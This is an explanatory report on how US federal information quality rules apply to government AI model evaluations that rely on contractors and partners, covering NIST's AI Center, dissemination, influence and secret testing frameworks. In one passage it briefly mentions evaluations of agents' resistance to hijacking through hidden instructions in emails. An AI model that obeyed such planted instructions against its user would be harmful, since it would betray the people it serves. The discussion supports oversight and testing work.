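# Scientific quality rules for government AI evaluation findings that rest on contracted work

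## The rules, the government testers and the outside work they use

The Information Quality Act, a short provision of a US spending law from December 2000, requires federal agencies to set quality standards for the information they publish and to give people affected by that information a way to request corrections. The White House and the agencies have since issued further guidance, including a requirement that the most important scientific information be peer reviewed. These rules cover unemployment figures, toxicology reports and, more recently, the results that government staff publish after testing an AI model. Outside companies and research bodies can do part of that testing, but the agency is still responsible for the quality of what it publishes as its own.

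### What the government tests, and why it publishes

An AI evaluation has four parts: a model, meaning one particular version of an AI system; a set of tasks, such as exam questions or pieces of software to repair; a test setup; and a score. The setup includes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of tries it gets, the state of the developer's safeguards and the grading method. The same model can score quite differently on the same tasks under another setup, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the setup. A benchmark is a test whose tasks and grading stay fixed so that many models can take it.

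DualChem is a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with a government partner and released in October 2026. It covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and Ph.D.-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable of their time), which were generally right about half the time. The best reached roughly 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question's risk was differed a good deal from the experts' ratings, and a model that recognized a question as possibly dual-use usually answered it anyway.

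A government has its own reasons to want such numbers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the benchmark gives officials another tool for assessing AI risk, and that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on familiar questions without having the general ability being tested. A public body that publishes its results also gives buyers, developers and other agencies a measurement that does not come from the seller. Scale kept the DualChem questions out of circulation to prevent overfitting, but this makes the score harder for outsiders to check, which causes some of the difficulty in applying the quality rules to AI testing.

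### The Center and its three names

Scale's partner is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. This report uses "the Center" for all three. NIST has also retitled its topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The partnership with Scale was announced in February 2025 and has continued through both name changes. The changes should not disadvantage someone with a complaint about an old finding, because the quality guidelines apply to what NIST disseminates, regardless of the unit's name at the time.

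The Center has no regulatory power, so it cannot keep a model off the market, fine a developer or order a repair. In its quality guidelines, NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency" and says that it therefore does not expect to publish *influential* scientific information, the category with the strictest requirements. This reasoning is somewhat weaker for AI testing, because a score can influence a buyer or another agency even without regulation.

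### From the statute to the executive order

*The Information Quality Act*, a Congressional Research Service report by Copeland and Simpson (2004), reprints the full text of the Act, which takes up less than a page. The Act requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write guidelines for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity of information" that agencies disseminate. Each agency must then write its own guidelines, set up "administrative mechanisms allowing affected persons to seek and obtain correction" and report the complaints it receives to OMB. The Act does not define its four quality terms, set a deadline for answering complaints or mention contractors. OMB therefore supplies nearly all of the detailed rules, and Copeland and Simpson observe that its interpretation of the Act has had a major effect on how agencies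 carry it out as a result.

OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity of Information* (2002) covers information that an agency disseminates, which is roughly what it releases itself or has others release for it. OMB set higher standards for more important information rather than writing one detailed standard for everything. Because "information quality comes at a cost," agencies may weigh that cost against the benefit of better quality. If a result has had formal peer review by independent outside experts, the agency may presume it is objective until a challenger makes a persuasive case against it.

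The same document sorted out the four statutory words. Quality became the umbrella term, with utility, objectivity and integrity as its parts.

Utility means how useful the information is to its intended users, including the public as well as the agency. A table of scores that omits the model versions would have little utility for a hospital deciding which system to buy, even if the testing was careful.

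Objectivity applies to both substance and presentation. The substance must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, which for scientific work means using sound statistical and research methods. The presentation must be accurate, clear, complete and unbiased, and NIST adds that it must put the information in a proper context. An evaluation can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose an agency correctly measured that a model answers 67% of a set of chemistry questions, then announced that the model could guide a novice to a weapon. The announcement would be unsound because nobody had tested novices.

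Under the rules, integrity means protecting information from unauthorized access or revision that could corrupt or falsify it. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, and the testers' honesty falls under objectivity instead. In AI testing, the obvious things to protect are the stored answers, the grading records and, for a benchmark like DualChem, the unpublished questions.

Another part of the 2002 guidelines could apply to AI work. OMB asks agencies that publish analyses of risk to human health, safety or the environment to adopt or adapt the principles Congress wrote for drinking water in 1996, which call for the best available peer-reviewed science and stated bounds on the risk. Copeland and Simpson report that critics doubted these principles should apply so far beyond drinking water. A test of whether a model helps people make toxic chemicals looks like such an analysis, though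 OMB clearly was not considering AI tests when it wrote the guidelines.

The Commerce Department issued its own guidelines in October 2002, and NIST's guidelines fall under them. Staff at the Center would work from the NIST document, which puts the general terms into practice through laboratory notebooks, statements of measurement uncertainty, review before release and an address for correction requests. Its main sentence on outside work covers third-party information, meaning information from other agencies, states or private bodies that NIST uses. NIST requires this information to be "of known quality" and commits to disclosing its limitations, assumptions, collection methods and uncertainties. NIST also describes information quality as one management objective among others, such as its mission and budget, which leaves a fair amount of room for judgment.

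Before December 2004, federal agencies had no government-wide standard for when they needed peer review. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued that month and published in the Federal Register the following January, requires qualified specialists to review influential scientific information before an agency releases it, and sets stricter requirements for the most influential assessments. It applies only to findings that represent an agency's official position. OMB issued the bulletin under the Information Quality Act and its own older powers over agency information and regulation. The first draft received 187 public comments and led to a National Academy of Sciences workshop with several hundred participants; the second draft received 57 comments.

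In 2019 OMB updated the guidelines for new kinds of data. Its memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, contains twenty numbered "implementation updates" and names the 2002 sliding scale "fitness for purpose." Several updates bear on outside testing. An agency that bases influential information on non-government sources should tell the public enough about the data and analysis for others to reproduce its conclusions. An agency that used specialized computer code for its analysis should release the code if law and policy allow. A footnote applies the guidelines to AI used to create information that the government disseminates. It does not mention AI as the subject of a test, but one evaluation can involve both, for example when testers use one model to grade another model's answers.

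In an interim notice of August 2019, NIST committed to following six of the memorandum's twenty updates. Five concerned correction requests and one concerned the definition of "influential"; none covered code or non-government sources. The current guidelines close that gap, at least on paper, because in them NIST treats the 2002 guidelines and the 2019 memorandum together as "the OMB Guidelines" and promises to comply with whichever parts apply.

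OMB answered agencies' recurring questions in December 2023, under the same title, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023). The answers help interpret the existing requirements but do not change them, and OMB states that the 2019 memorandum builds on the 2002 guidelines and does not replace them. One answer deals with research whose underlying data an agency cannot make public, a situation also faced by testers who keep their questions secret. The agency may still use the research, but it should look for other ways to be transparent, such as giving outsiders limited access, and it remains responsible for judging whether the data suit the purpose.

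President Donald Trump added the newest rules on May 23, 2025 with Executive Order 14303, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). Under the order's nine criteria, science should be reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty. Researchers should draw on several disciplines, question their own assumptions, frame falsifiable hypotheses, accept negative results as good outcomes, and have no conflicts of interest. Peer reviewers should be unbiased.

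The clause that matters more for outside work requires agency heads, as far as practicable, to make contractors follow the order's rules "as though they were agency employees." It applies to the contractor's conduct, through the agency, while the older rules apply to the agency's product and mostly not to the contractor. The order also has large gaps. It covers national security functions only to the extent that the agency head decides it should, and testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons or cyberattacks could well count as such a function. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A senior appointee in each agency handles alleged violations and corrects information in line with the Information Quality Act. NIST's quality guidelines do not mention the order, although they were last updated more than a year after it.

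The rules differ in legal force as well as in date. The statute is binding and requires OMB to issue guidelines, and agency guidelines must conform to OMB's. An executive order directs officials within the discretion the law leaves them.

OMB does not appear to have revised any of its quality documents in 2026. NIST's page, updated on July 8, still relied on the guidelines of 2002, the bulletin of 2004 and the memorandum of 2019. Congress may force a revision. The House passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* on February 24, 2026, and the Senate received it the next day. LegisLetter's *H.R. 6329* recorded no later step as of May. The bill would give OMB a year from enactment to update its guidelines and agencies another year to update theirs. It focuses on the influential information behind rules and guidance, so it would apply to a free-standing test score mainly when an agency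 relied on that score to write a rule or guidance.

### A check on bad science or a brake on rules

Congress left almost no record of what it intended the Act to do. It added the text to a bill of more than 700 pages without a hearing, debate or committee report. Copeland and Simpson name Representative Jo Ann Emerson as the generally accepted sponsor, and note that some press reports credit Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official whose advocacy group received support from trade associations and private firms.

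Supporters and critics disagreed about its purpose from the start. Supporters, many of them regulated businesses, expected it to make agencies use the best available science and to help the resulting rules survive in court. The US Chamber of Commerce called it "the most significant change to the federal rulemaking process" in more than fifty years. Environmental and consumer groups, among them OMB Watch and Public Citizen, thought regulated firms could use it to slow or stop health and safety standards. They also feared that agencies would publish less, since "quality" can be interpreted in many ways and almost any study can be faulted on some point.

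The first year of requests partly supports both accounts, since industry used the Act most and some of the errors it found were real. OMB told Congress that the Act had prompted only about 35 substantive requests. Agencies logged 24,618 in all, but 24,433 of those asked for changes to flood-insurance maps. OMB Watch counted 98 challenges and found that nearly three-quarters came from industry, a figure that OMB had left out. OMB saw no sign that rulemaking had slowed, but it relied on its own impressions and had not collected data. In one valid complaint, a chemical company got the National Toxicology Program to take down the abstract of a draft report because a test sample had contained a contaminant. Environmental groups also used the process, and obtained a review that the Forest Service had not made readily available.

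The argument has recurred with each new set of rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, a sympathetic account of the 2019 memorandum, records that Inside Climate News and the Union of Concerned Scientists immediately called the memorandum an attempt to restrict the use of science. The 2025 order drew a sharper version of this criticism. In *This proposed rule could change American science forever*, the Federation of American Scientists objects that the order put political appointees in charge of deciding what counts as a violation, whereas earlier integrity policies had tried to keep politics out.

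The Center writes no regulations, so a developer with a poor score could not use the process to delay one. It could still use the process to contest the score, and would have a motive to do so. Most requests in the first year challenged reports, notices and web pages, which are the forms the Center's findings take. The main risk is that such requests would take up staff time and perhaps make the Center increasingly reluctant to publish results that name a company.

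### The legal forms of outside work

All the testing, data and analysis that others produce for the Center or with it can be called contracted work, but the legal form of the arrangement affects who controls the results.

Under a purchase contract, the agency buys something for its own use. It might pay a firm to write test questions, or to run a set of models and hand over the records. The agency sets the specification, and it can demand the evidence behind a number if the contract provides for it. Contract work does not always get the same review as staff work. NIST's Editorial Review Board reviews economic impact studies written by NIST staff, but the agency leaves review of contractors' studies to the employees who oversee the contract. An agency can also buy the review. OMB hired an outside organization to assemble the slate of reviewers for a 2023 peer review of draft guidance on valuing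 ecosystems, according to its *Information Policy* page.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a joint project. The federal laboratory may contribute people, equipment and expertise, but not money, and the partner contributes its own resources. DualChem came out of a CRADA. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale's research lead worked alongside the Center, while Scale released the benchmark and the scores. Fenkell said that the government is responsible for analyzing the results and making the policy decisions, and that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any field officials care about. Readers of a joint finding should know that this offer, though reasonable, is also a sales pitch.

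A grant supports research that the recipient directs. For example, a university group might use one to develop a better measure of how much a model helps a novice. The researchers typically decide whether to publish and what to write, and OMB does not treat their publication as the agency's own merely because the agency paid for it. A proposed federal grants rule may reduce that independence. According to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, the rule would require applicants to demonstrate a commitment to Gold Standard Science and would give a senior appointee the final decision on each discretionary award.

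A federally funded research and development center is a privately run organization that does research for the government under a long-term agreement. Several national laboratories have this form, and their knowledge of weapons and their secure computers make them well suited to testing models on dangerous subjects. Copeland and Simpson list government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, such as defense laboratories, among the bodies that the Act does not cover. A laboratory of that kind could therefore publish AI test results without being subject to the quality rules, but the rules would apply if the Center published the same results as its own finding.

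Seconded staff are people whom a university, company or other body lends to the agency temporarily. They may write code or grade answers alongside civil servants, and the published finding need not show who did which work. The executive order refers to employees, as defined in the federal civil-service statute, and to contractors. Depending on the paperwork, a person on loan may be neither, and the Center would then have to write the duties it wants into the loan agreement.

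## Deciding whether the rules cover a finding

The quality rules apply only to information that an agency disseminates, so anyone with a complaint about an AI test result must first determine whether an agency disseminated it. NIST will not consider a request to correct information it never disseminated, although the Commerce Department still counts the rejected request in its report to OMB. Dissemination is usually easy to judge when the Center's own staff ran the test and posted the result. It is harder to judge when an outside body ran the test, wrote it up or released it.

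### What counts as dissemination

NIST defines dissemination as "agency initiated or sponsored distribution of information to the public." Outside work can qualify in either way.

Agency-initiated distribution is NIST's own release of information that reflects its policies or supports them, even in part. It also includes material that someone else prepared, if NIST as an institution releases it "in a manner that reasonably suggests that the Agency agrees with the information." The test is the impression the release gives, not what NIST's staff privately think of the work. If the Center posted a contractor's table of scores under its own name and without comment, most readers would assume that it agreed with the scores, and the rules would cover the table.

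Agency-sponsored distribution happens when NIST tells an outside party to release information, or when NIST "has the authority to review and approve the information before release." Having the authority is enough, so a contract clause that lets the Center approve drafts counts even if nobody at the Center reads them. A right to comment is weaker, because a partner that must send the Center a draft a month ahead but can ignore its comments still decides what to publish.

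A right to strike out classified or proprietary details is harder to categorize, and NIST's guidelines do not cover it. Removing a few details is probably not the same as approving the findings, though a challenger could argue that anyone who can hold up a release has the power to approve it.

If NIST only funds the work, as with a typical grant, and the researcher controls publication, NIST is not a sponsor, even if the government owns the rights to the results.

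### What NIST leaves out

Sharing information within the government does not count as dissemination, nor does distributing it only to an agency's employees, contractors or grantees. For example, the Center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration that, according to NIST, will support AI evaluation during federal procurement. The quality rules would not apply to a result the Center shared under that agreement, even though the result could influence which models the government buys.

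The rules also exclude correspondence and reports that NIST prepares for a single customer. One of NIST's examples is the calibration report, which gives the accuracy of a customer's instrument. A letter to a developer about how its unreleased model performed would fit the same description. NIST says its commitment to quality extends to such customers, but the developer could not use the formal correction process.

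NIST's definition of dissemination excludes all press releases, but its longer list of exclusions leaves out press releases, fact sheets and press conferences only if they announce information "NIST has disseminated elsewhere." The difference rarely matters, because there is usually a report behind the announcement that a complainant can challenge. It would matter if the Center announced a score in a press release and published nothing else, because the rules would then cover the release under the list but not under the definition. The list has the better rationale here, since under the definition an agency could avoid the rules just by choosing a format.

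The exclusion for opinions applies only when the presentation makes clear that the statement is someone's opinion, rather than fact or the agency's view. Cautious wording does not turn a finding into an opinion. When the Center writes that a model was "probably" the most capable of its kind, it is still offering its official assessment.

If the Center copies a number from another organization's page into its own text, it is disseminating that number, but linking to the page does not count as disseminating the page.

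NIST also treats "fundamental research communications" as outside the scope of OMB's guidelines. These include journal manuscripts, software documentation and manuscripts for NIST's own technical series. NIST still expects them to meet the quality standards and sends them to its Editorial Review Board. The Center therefore has some influence over whether the guidelines cover a finding, because it can choose where to publish.

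### When the Center approves a contractor's report

The most difficult exclusion for outside testing covers "findings, reports, and other materials" that NIST's employees, contractors or grantees publish or distribute. It can conflict with the approval test.

Suppose the Center hires a firm to test how well a model finds software flaws. The contract lets the Center approve the firm's report, and the firm posts the approved report on its own website. The rules cover the report under the approval test because NIST sponsored its release, but the exclusion exempts it because a contractor published it. NIST does not state which provision prevails.

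On one reading, the exclusion prevails because it is the more specific provision and appears in a list of information that the guidelines do not cover. A nearby entry excludes documents that NIST did not write, but only "as long as the documents are not disseminated by NIST." The entry on contractors has no such limit, which suggests that NIST did not intend one. On this reading, the Center could approve a contractor's findings line by line, have the contractor publish them, and have no duty under NIST's guidelines to correct them.

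The other reading is that the exclusion covers only what contractors publish by their own choice. The strongest evidence is that the same entry also names employees. NIST can act only through its employees, so excluding the official reports they post would remove nearly all of NIST's scientific output from guidelines that expressly cover scientific information. The entry makes more sense if it refers to work that employees publish on their own account as researchers, and the same should be true for contractors. The approval test would also rarely matter under the first reading, because contractors and grantees are the outside parties whose releases NIST is most likely to control. NIST also lists economic impact studies among the information it covers, and contractors write some of them.

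The second reading is stronger, but if a right of approval brings a contractor's report under the rules, an agency that wants to avoid them has a reason to give up that right, and the report may then get less checking. Until NIST settles the question, the safer course for the Center is to state in each contract who decides on release, and to treat any report it has the power to approve as covered.

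### Five cases

The rules cover a report posted on CAISI's own web page, such as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment tested an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It compared GLM-5.2 with other models on general ability, hacking skill, safeguards against misuse and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as emails to turn an AI agent against its user. CAISI released the assessment on NIST's website on July 17, 2026, with a short summary.

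NIST initiated this distribution, and its guidelines list websites among the formats they apply to. The assessment's cover names the Center and NIST but no individual authors, so employees do not appear to have published it on their own. If the Center had issued the same text in NIST's technical series, NIST could have argued that it was a fundamental research communication, though that argument would be fairly weak for a test of a commercial product.

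Joint work on NIST's website gets the same treatment. In July the Center and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They did not divide the findings between them, so a reader would assume that NIST agrees with all of them. UK AISI also lists the assessment on its own website, but NIST's guidelines would not apply to a copy that UK AISI releases independently.

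Because the rules cover both assessments, an affected person can ask NIST to correct or explain their different figures for GLM-5.2. The model scored 21.4% in the first assessment and 24% in the second on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The second assessment doesn't explain the difference, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a change in the test setup.

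The rules also cover a contractor's result inside that report, as part of the report. The Center ran the tests of GLM-5.2 itself, but it used a good deal of outside material. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and researchers at New York University developed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI developed two of the other benchmarks, which the Center also used to score OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. If the Center had hired a firm to run one of these tests and printed the firm's score in its main table, readers would reasonably think NIST agreed with the score, so NIST would have to meet its requirements for third-party information.

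The result can be different if CAISI quotes a claim without adopting it. Z.ai had stated that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI quoted this, then commented that GLM-5.2 had done significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. CAISI was clearly not agreeing with Z.ai, so the rules require NIST to quote Z.ai accurately and to support its own comment, but they do not make NIST responsible for Z.ai's claim.

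If the contractor also publishes its result separately, that publication needs its own analysis under the approval test.

The rules probably do not cover **a benchmark that a CRADA partner publishes**, unless the Center directed the release or had authority to approve it. Scale's DualChem came out of a CRADA, and NIST has announced another with the nonprofit OpenMined. The contractor exclusion does not clearly apply, because it names employees, contractors and grantees, and a CRADA partner is not obviously any of these. That leaves the approval test, which depends on the agreement's publication terms.

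Joint work on a benchmark's tasks does not by itself bring the benchmark under the rules. The Center might choose the subject, lend staff and analyze the scores while the partner remains free to publish what it likes. But if the agreement stops the partner from releasing scores until the Center approves them, the rules cover the release, even if it appears on a company's website under the company's name. NIST can also bring the benchmark under the rules later by publishing the scores in a way that suggests it agrees with them.

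The rules do not cover a developer's system card that reports government testing. A system card describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and may include what government testers found. The developer decides whether to publish the card and what to put in it. The Center's own report to the developer is correspondence, and a link from the Center's website to the card would not bring the card under the rules.

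If the developer describes the government's result too favorably, NIST has nothing to correct under these rules, because it hasn't disseminated that description. This could change if the Center repeated the result in a publication of its own, or if it had a contractual right to approve the paragraph about its testing. In the second case, NIST would have sponsored that paragraph but not the rest of the card.

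The rules do not cover a classified assessment, because the government has not distributed it to the public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up such assessments. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share them with AI developers and researchers. Sharing one with a single company would count as correspondence, so the rules still would not cover it. If an agency later published an unclassified summary, the rules could cover the summary under that agency's guidelines.

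### The pause in public reports

The effect of the quality rules therefore depends on how much the government publishes, and the rules do not require it to publish anything. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The directive came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

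The order gives the main work to other parts of the government. It directs the Treasury secretary, the NSA director and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. These officials also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order was assigning the Center's existing work to a new group.

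Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. He acknowledged the security risks and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

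In November the Associated Press reported that the Center "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress started asking why in August (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the Center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the connection could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and had no permanent leader.

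The AP's statement is too broad if it refers to the whole period since June. The Center released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, and updated the Kimi K3 assessment on August 12. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai did not release until August 14. Two other items carry the Center's newest name, so they date from autumn. One sets out practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The other invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift," which is how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

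The pause may have been narrower than the news stories suggest. The Center's listed items since June cover three models, all Chinese. This would fit either an instruction to stop publishing reviews of American models or a general pause with exceptions, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

The Center still publishes some American results for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, an early version of Mythos scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The Kimi K3 assessment includes a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the strongest American models completed 28.5. The rules cover both these comparison scores and the scores of the model under review, but not the choice of which models to report on. Every published figure could therefore be accurate while the public still learned much less about American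 models than about Chinese ones.

### The unpublished framework

The order also led to a framework for testing frontier models before their release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

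The nonprofit Protect Democracy challenged the secrecy by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Hale (2026) covered the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A coalition from the left and right also called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favored big companies, since they had seen the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

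As a result of the lawsuit, the government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little of the framework, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement in September. Despite the agreement, Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

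Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the quality rules would not cover the records. NIST's definition of dissemination, which is based on OMB's, excludes responses to Freedom of Information Act requests. People could read the framework and criticize it, but they could not file a request for correction unless the government also published it on its own initiative.

The government's security argument is strongest for the details of the tests. A full record of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might adjust a model to score just below it. The argument is weaker for overall scores, because the Center published scores for hacking ability in July without including instructions for an attack. It is weakest for the framework, which the government has not classified and has already shown to three companies.

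Critics also argue that secrecy makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors, which would not require publishing the classified tests. These centers do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, and government agencies would keep the final decision. This would add some time and cost, but it would give classified assessments an independent check that the quality rules cannot provide.

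## Deciding whether a finding is influential

If the quality rules cover a finding, the agency must decide whether it is influential. Everything an agency disseminates must meet the basic standards, but influential scientific information must also go through peer review before release. For such information, the agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the result.

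OMB considers a result reproducible if an outsider can analyze the same data with the same methods and get a similar answer. Nobody has to repeat the experiment. For an AI test, this would usually mean recalculating the score from the model's stored answers, without running the model again. If the data have to stay secret, the agency must carry out "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. In every case, it must disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions.

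### OMB's two tests

Under OMB's original 2002 test, information is influential if the agency can reasonably expect its release to have "a clear and substantial impact" on public policy or on decisions in the private sector, provided that the policy or decision is an important one. Commenters complained that an earlier, broader version would require agencies to speculate. OMB agreed and added "clear and substantial" to reduce the guesswork.

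The 2019 memorandum, M-19-15, repeats this test and adds a narrower one for use "in the context of a policy decision." Under the narrower test, information is influential if it is "a principal basis for a decision by a federal decision-maker," meaning that without it the decision would be difficult to reach or would lose its fundamental scientific support. A study can therefore support a very important decision without being influential, if officials could easily have reached the same decision without it.

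An AI evaluation can be influential under one test but not the other. If a report leads hundreds of companies to stop using a model, but no federal official makes a decision because of it, the report is influential under the 2002 test but not under the principal-basis test. If an agency bans a model from its computers mainly because of a score, the score is probably influential under both.

OMB does not appear to have meant the narrower test to replace the broader one. Its 2019 memorandum gives the main federal economic indicators, such as gross domestic product and the unemployment rate, as its example of influential information, without naming any decision that depends on them. OMB also confirmed in its 2023 answers to agencies that the 2002 guidelines still apply.

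The Peer Review Bulletin also supports the broader test. OMB explains there that information can have a significant economic impact without being part of a rulemaking. Its example is a technology whose commercial prospects depend partly on how the government describes it. OMB adds that a federal risk assessment can affect what state agencies or international bodies do. A government report on whether an AI model is secure enough to use fits this description well.

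### How NIST narrows the test

NIST's guidelines define "influential" twice, in slightly different words. "Influential scientific, financial, or statistical information" must have an impact on "important public policy and private sector decisions," while "influential scientific information" must have an impact on "important public policies or private sector decisions."

Read literally, "and" requires both kinds of impact, so a report that changed what companies bought but did not affect public policy would be influential only under the definition with "or." OMB uses the longer phrase for its reproducibility requirement and the shorter one for peer review. Oddly, NIST would then have to send the report to peer reviewers but would not have to make it reproducible.

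"Or" is the better reading in both places. OMB uses it in the 2002 guidelines and in the bulletin, and NIST has promised to comply with both. The "and" may be loose drafting, since people often use "and" to list two things when either would do. A copy of the page archived in 2013 contains the same two definitions and a third, since removed, that uses OMB's "or."

NIST's instructions to its program managers narrow the test much more. Managers should classify a product as influential if it states NIST's official position and also meets the description in M-19-15. But NIST quotes only the principal-basis passage, omitting the broader test just before it, and inserts "[federal]" before "policy decision." A manager who followed this would ignore effects on companies and state governments.

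OMB lets each agency define "influential" in ways that suit its work. NIST describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, so private sector decisions are among the main things its work is supposed to affect. A definition that leaves them out does not suit the agency very well.

The Department of the Interior's *What is Influential and Highly Influential?* provides an example of a fuller test. Information is more likely to be influential if it affects a broad range of parties, such as a whole industry, than if it affects a single company. The department also considers how intense the impact is. An evaluation of one developer's model could have a broad impact by this standard, because it could affect every business that uses the model or is thinking of using it.

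### NIST's claim that it publishes nothing influential

NIST still says on its page, as updated in July 2026, that it does not expect to disseminate influential scientific information because it is a non-regulatory agency. In a footnote, it adds that it does not currently produce or sponsor any, and so has no peer review agenda, which is a public list of the influential publications an agency is planning and its plans for having them reviewed. OMB requires agencies to update the agenda at least every six months and to let the public comment on the review plans. Without an agenda, outsiders have no regular way to argue that a report needs peer review before it comes out.

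NIST gave a different reason on its 2013 page, where it reached the same conclusion "based on the review it has conducted." In its August 2019 notice, NIST repeated the conclusion without mentioning a review, but it also accepted OMB's instruction to identify which types of its information are influential. The current page lists no such types.

The older reason was better because an agency can repeat a review when its work changes. The Center did not exist in 2013, so NIST's review that year cannot have covered AI evaluations.

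The newer reason conflicts with OMB's example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the GDP figures, is a non-regulatory part of the Commerce Department, like NIST, yet OMB treats GDP as influential. NIST's expectation may be reasonable for much of its other work, such as calibrating instruments. Because it is only an expectation, NIST could classify a particular AI report as influential without first changing its guidelines.

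### Testing the claim on the DeepSeek report

The Center's reports on Chinese models are the best test of NIST's position, and the 2025 report on DeepSeek has the clearest record of use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced it on September 30, 2025. The Center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's were behind on performance, cost and security. Some of the tests were private benchmarks the Center built with universities and other federal agencies, so the report relied partly on outside work.

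The report was part of government policy from the start, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the Center to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation "groundbreaking" and said DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

Members of Congress used the report too. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, the report could strengthen the case for a ban, and Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Senator Budd also cited the Center's DeepSeek reports in his June 2026 letter.

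The evidence on purchasing bans is weaker. LaHood's bill was already before Congress when the report came out, and Texas and New York had barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. The report did not cause these measures, though it may have helped justify such bans afterwards.

There is also little direct evidence about companies. Budd's claim that the reports had helped American businesses was general, and he made it while arguing that the Center should be allowed to publish. It is less convincing than a company's own explanation of why it dropped a model. A company could have avoided DeepSeek for other reasons, such as concern about sending data to China.

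#### Under the "clear and substantial impact" test

The argument against calling the report influential is that OMB chose the words "clear and substantial" to exclude speculative effects, and nobody has shown how much effect the report had. Most of the politicians who cited it had already made up their minds. According to MeriTalk, the Center also called the results preliminary, said it was not endorsing any model, and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations."

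These caveats affect how much readers should trust the results, but they are not evidence that readers will ignore the results. A preliminary finding can still influence a purchase, especially when a cabinet secretary repeats it without the caveats.

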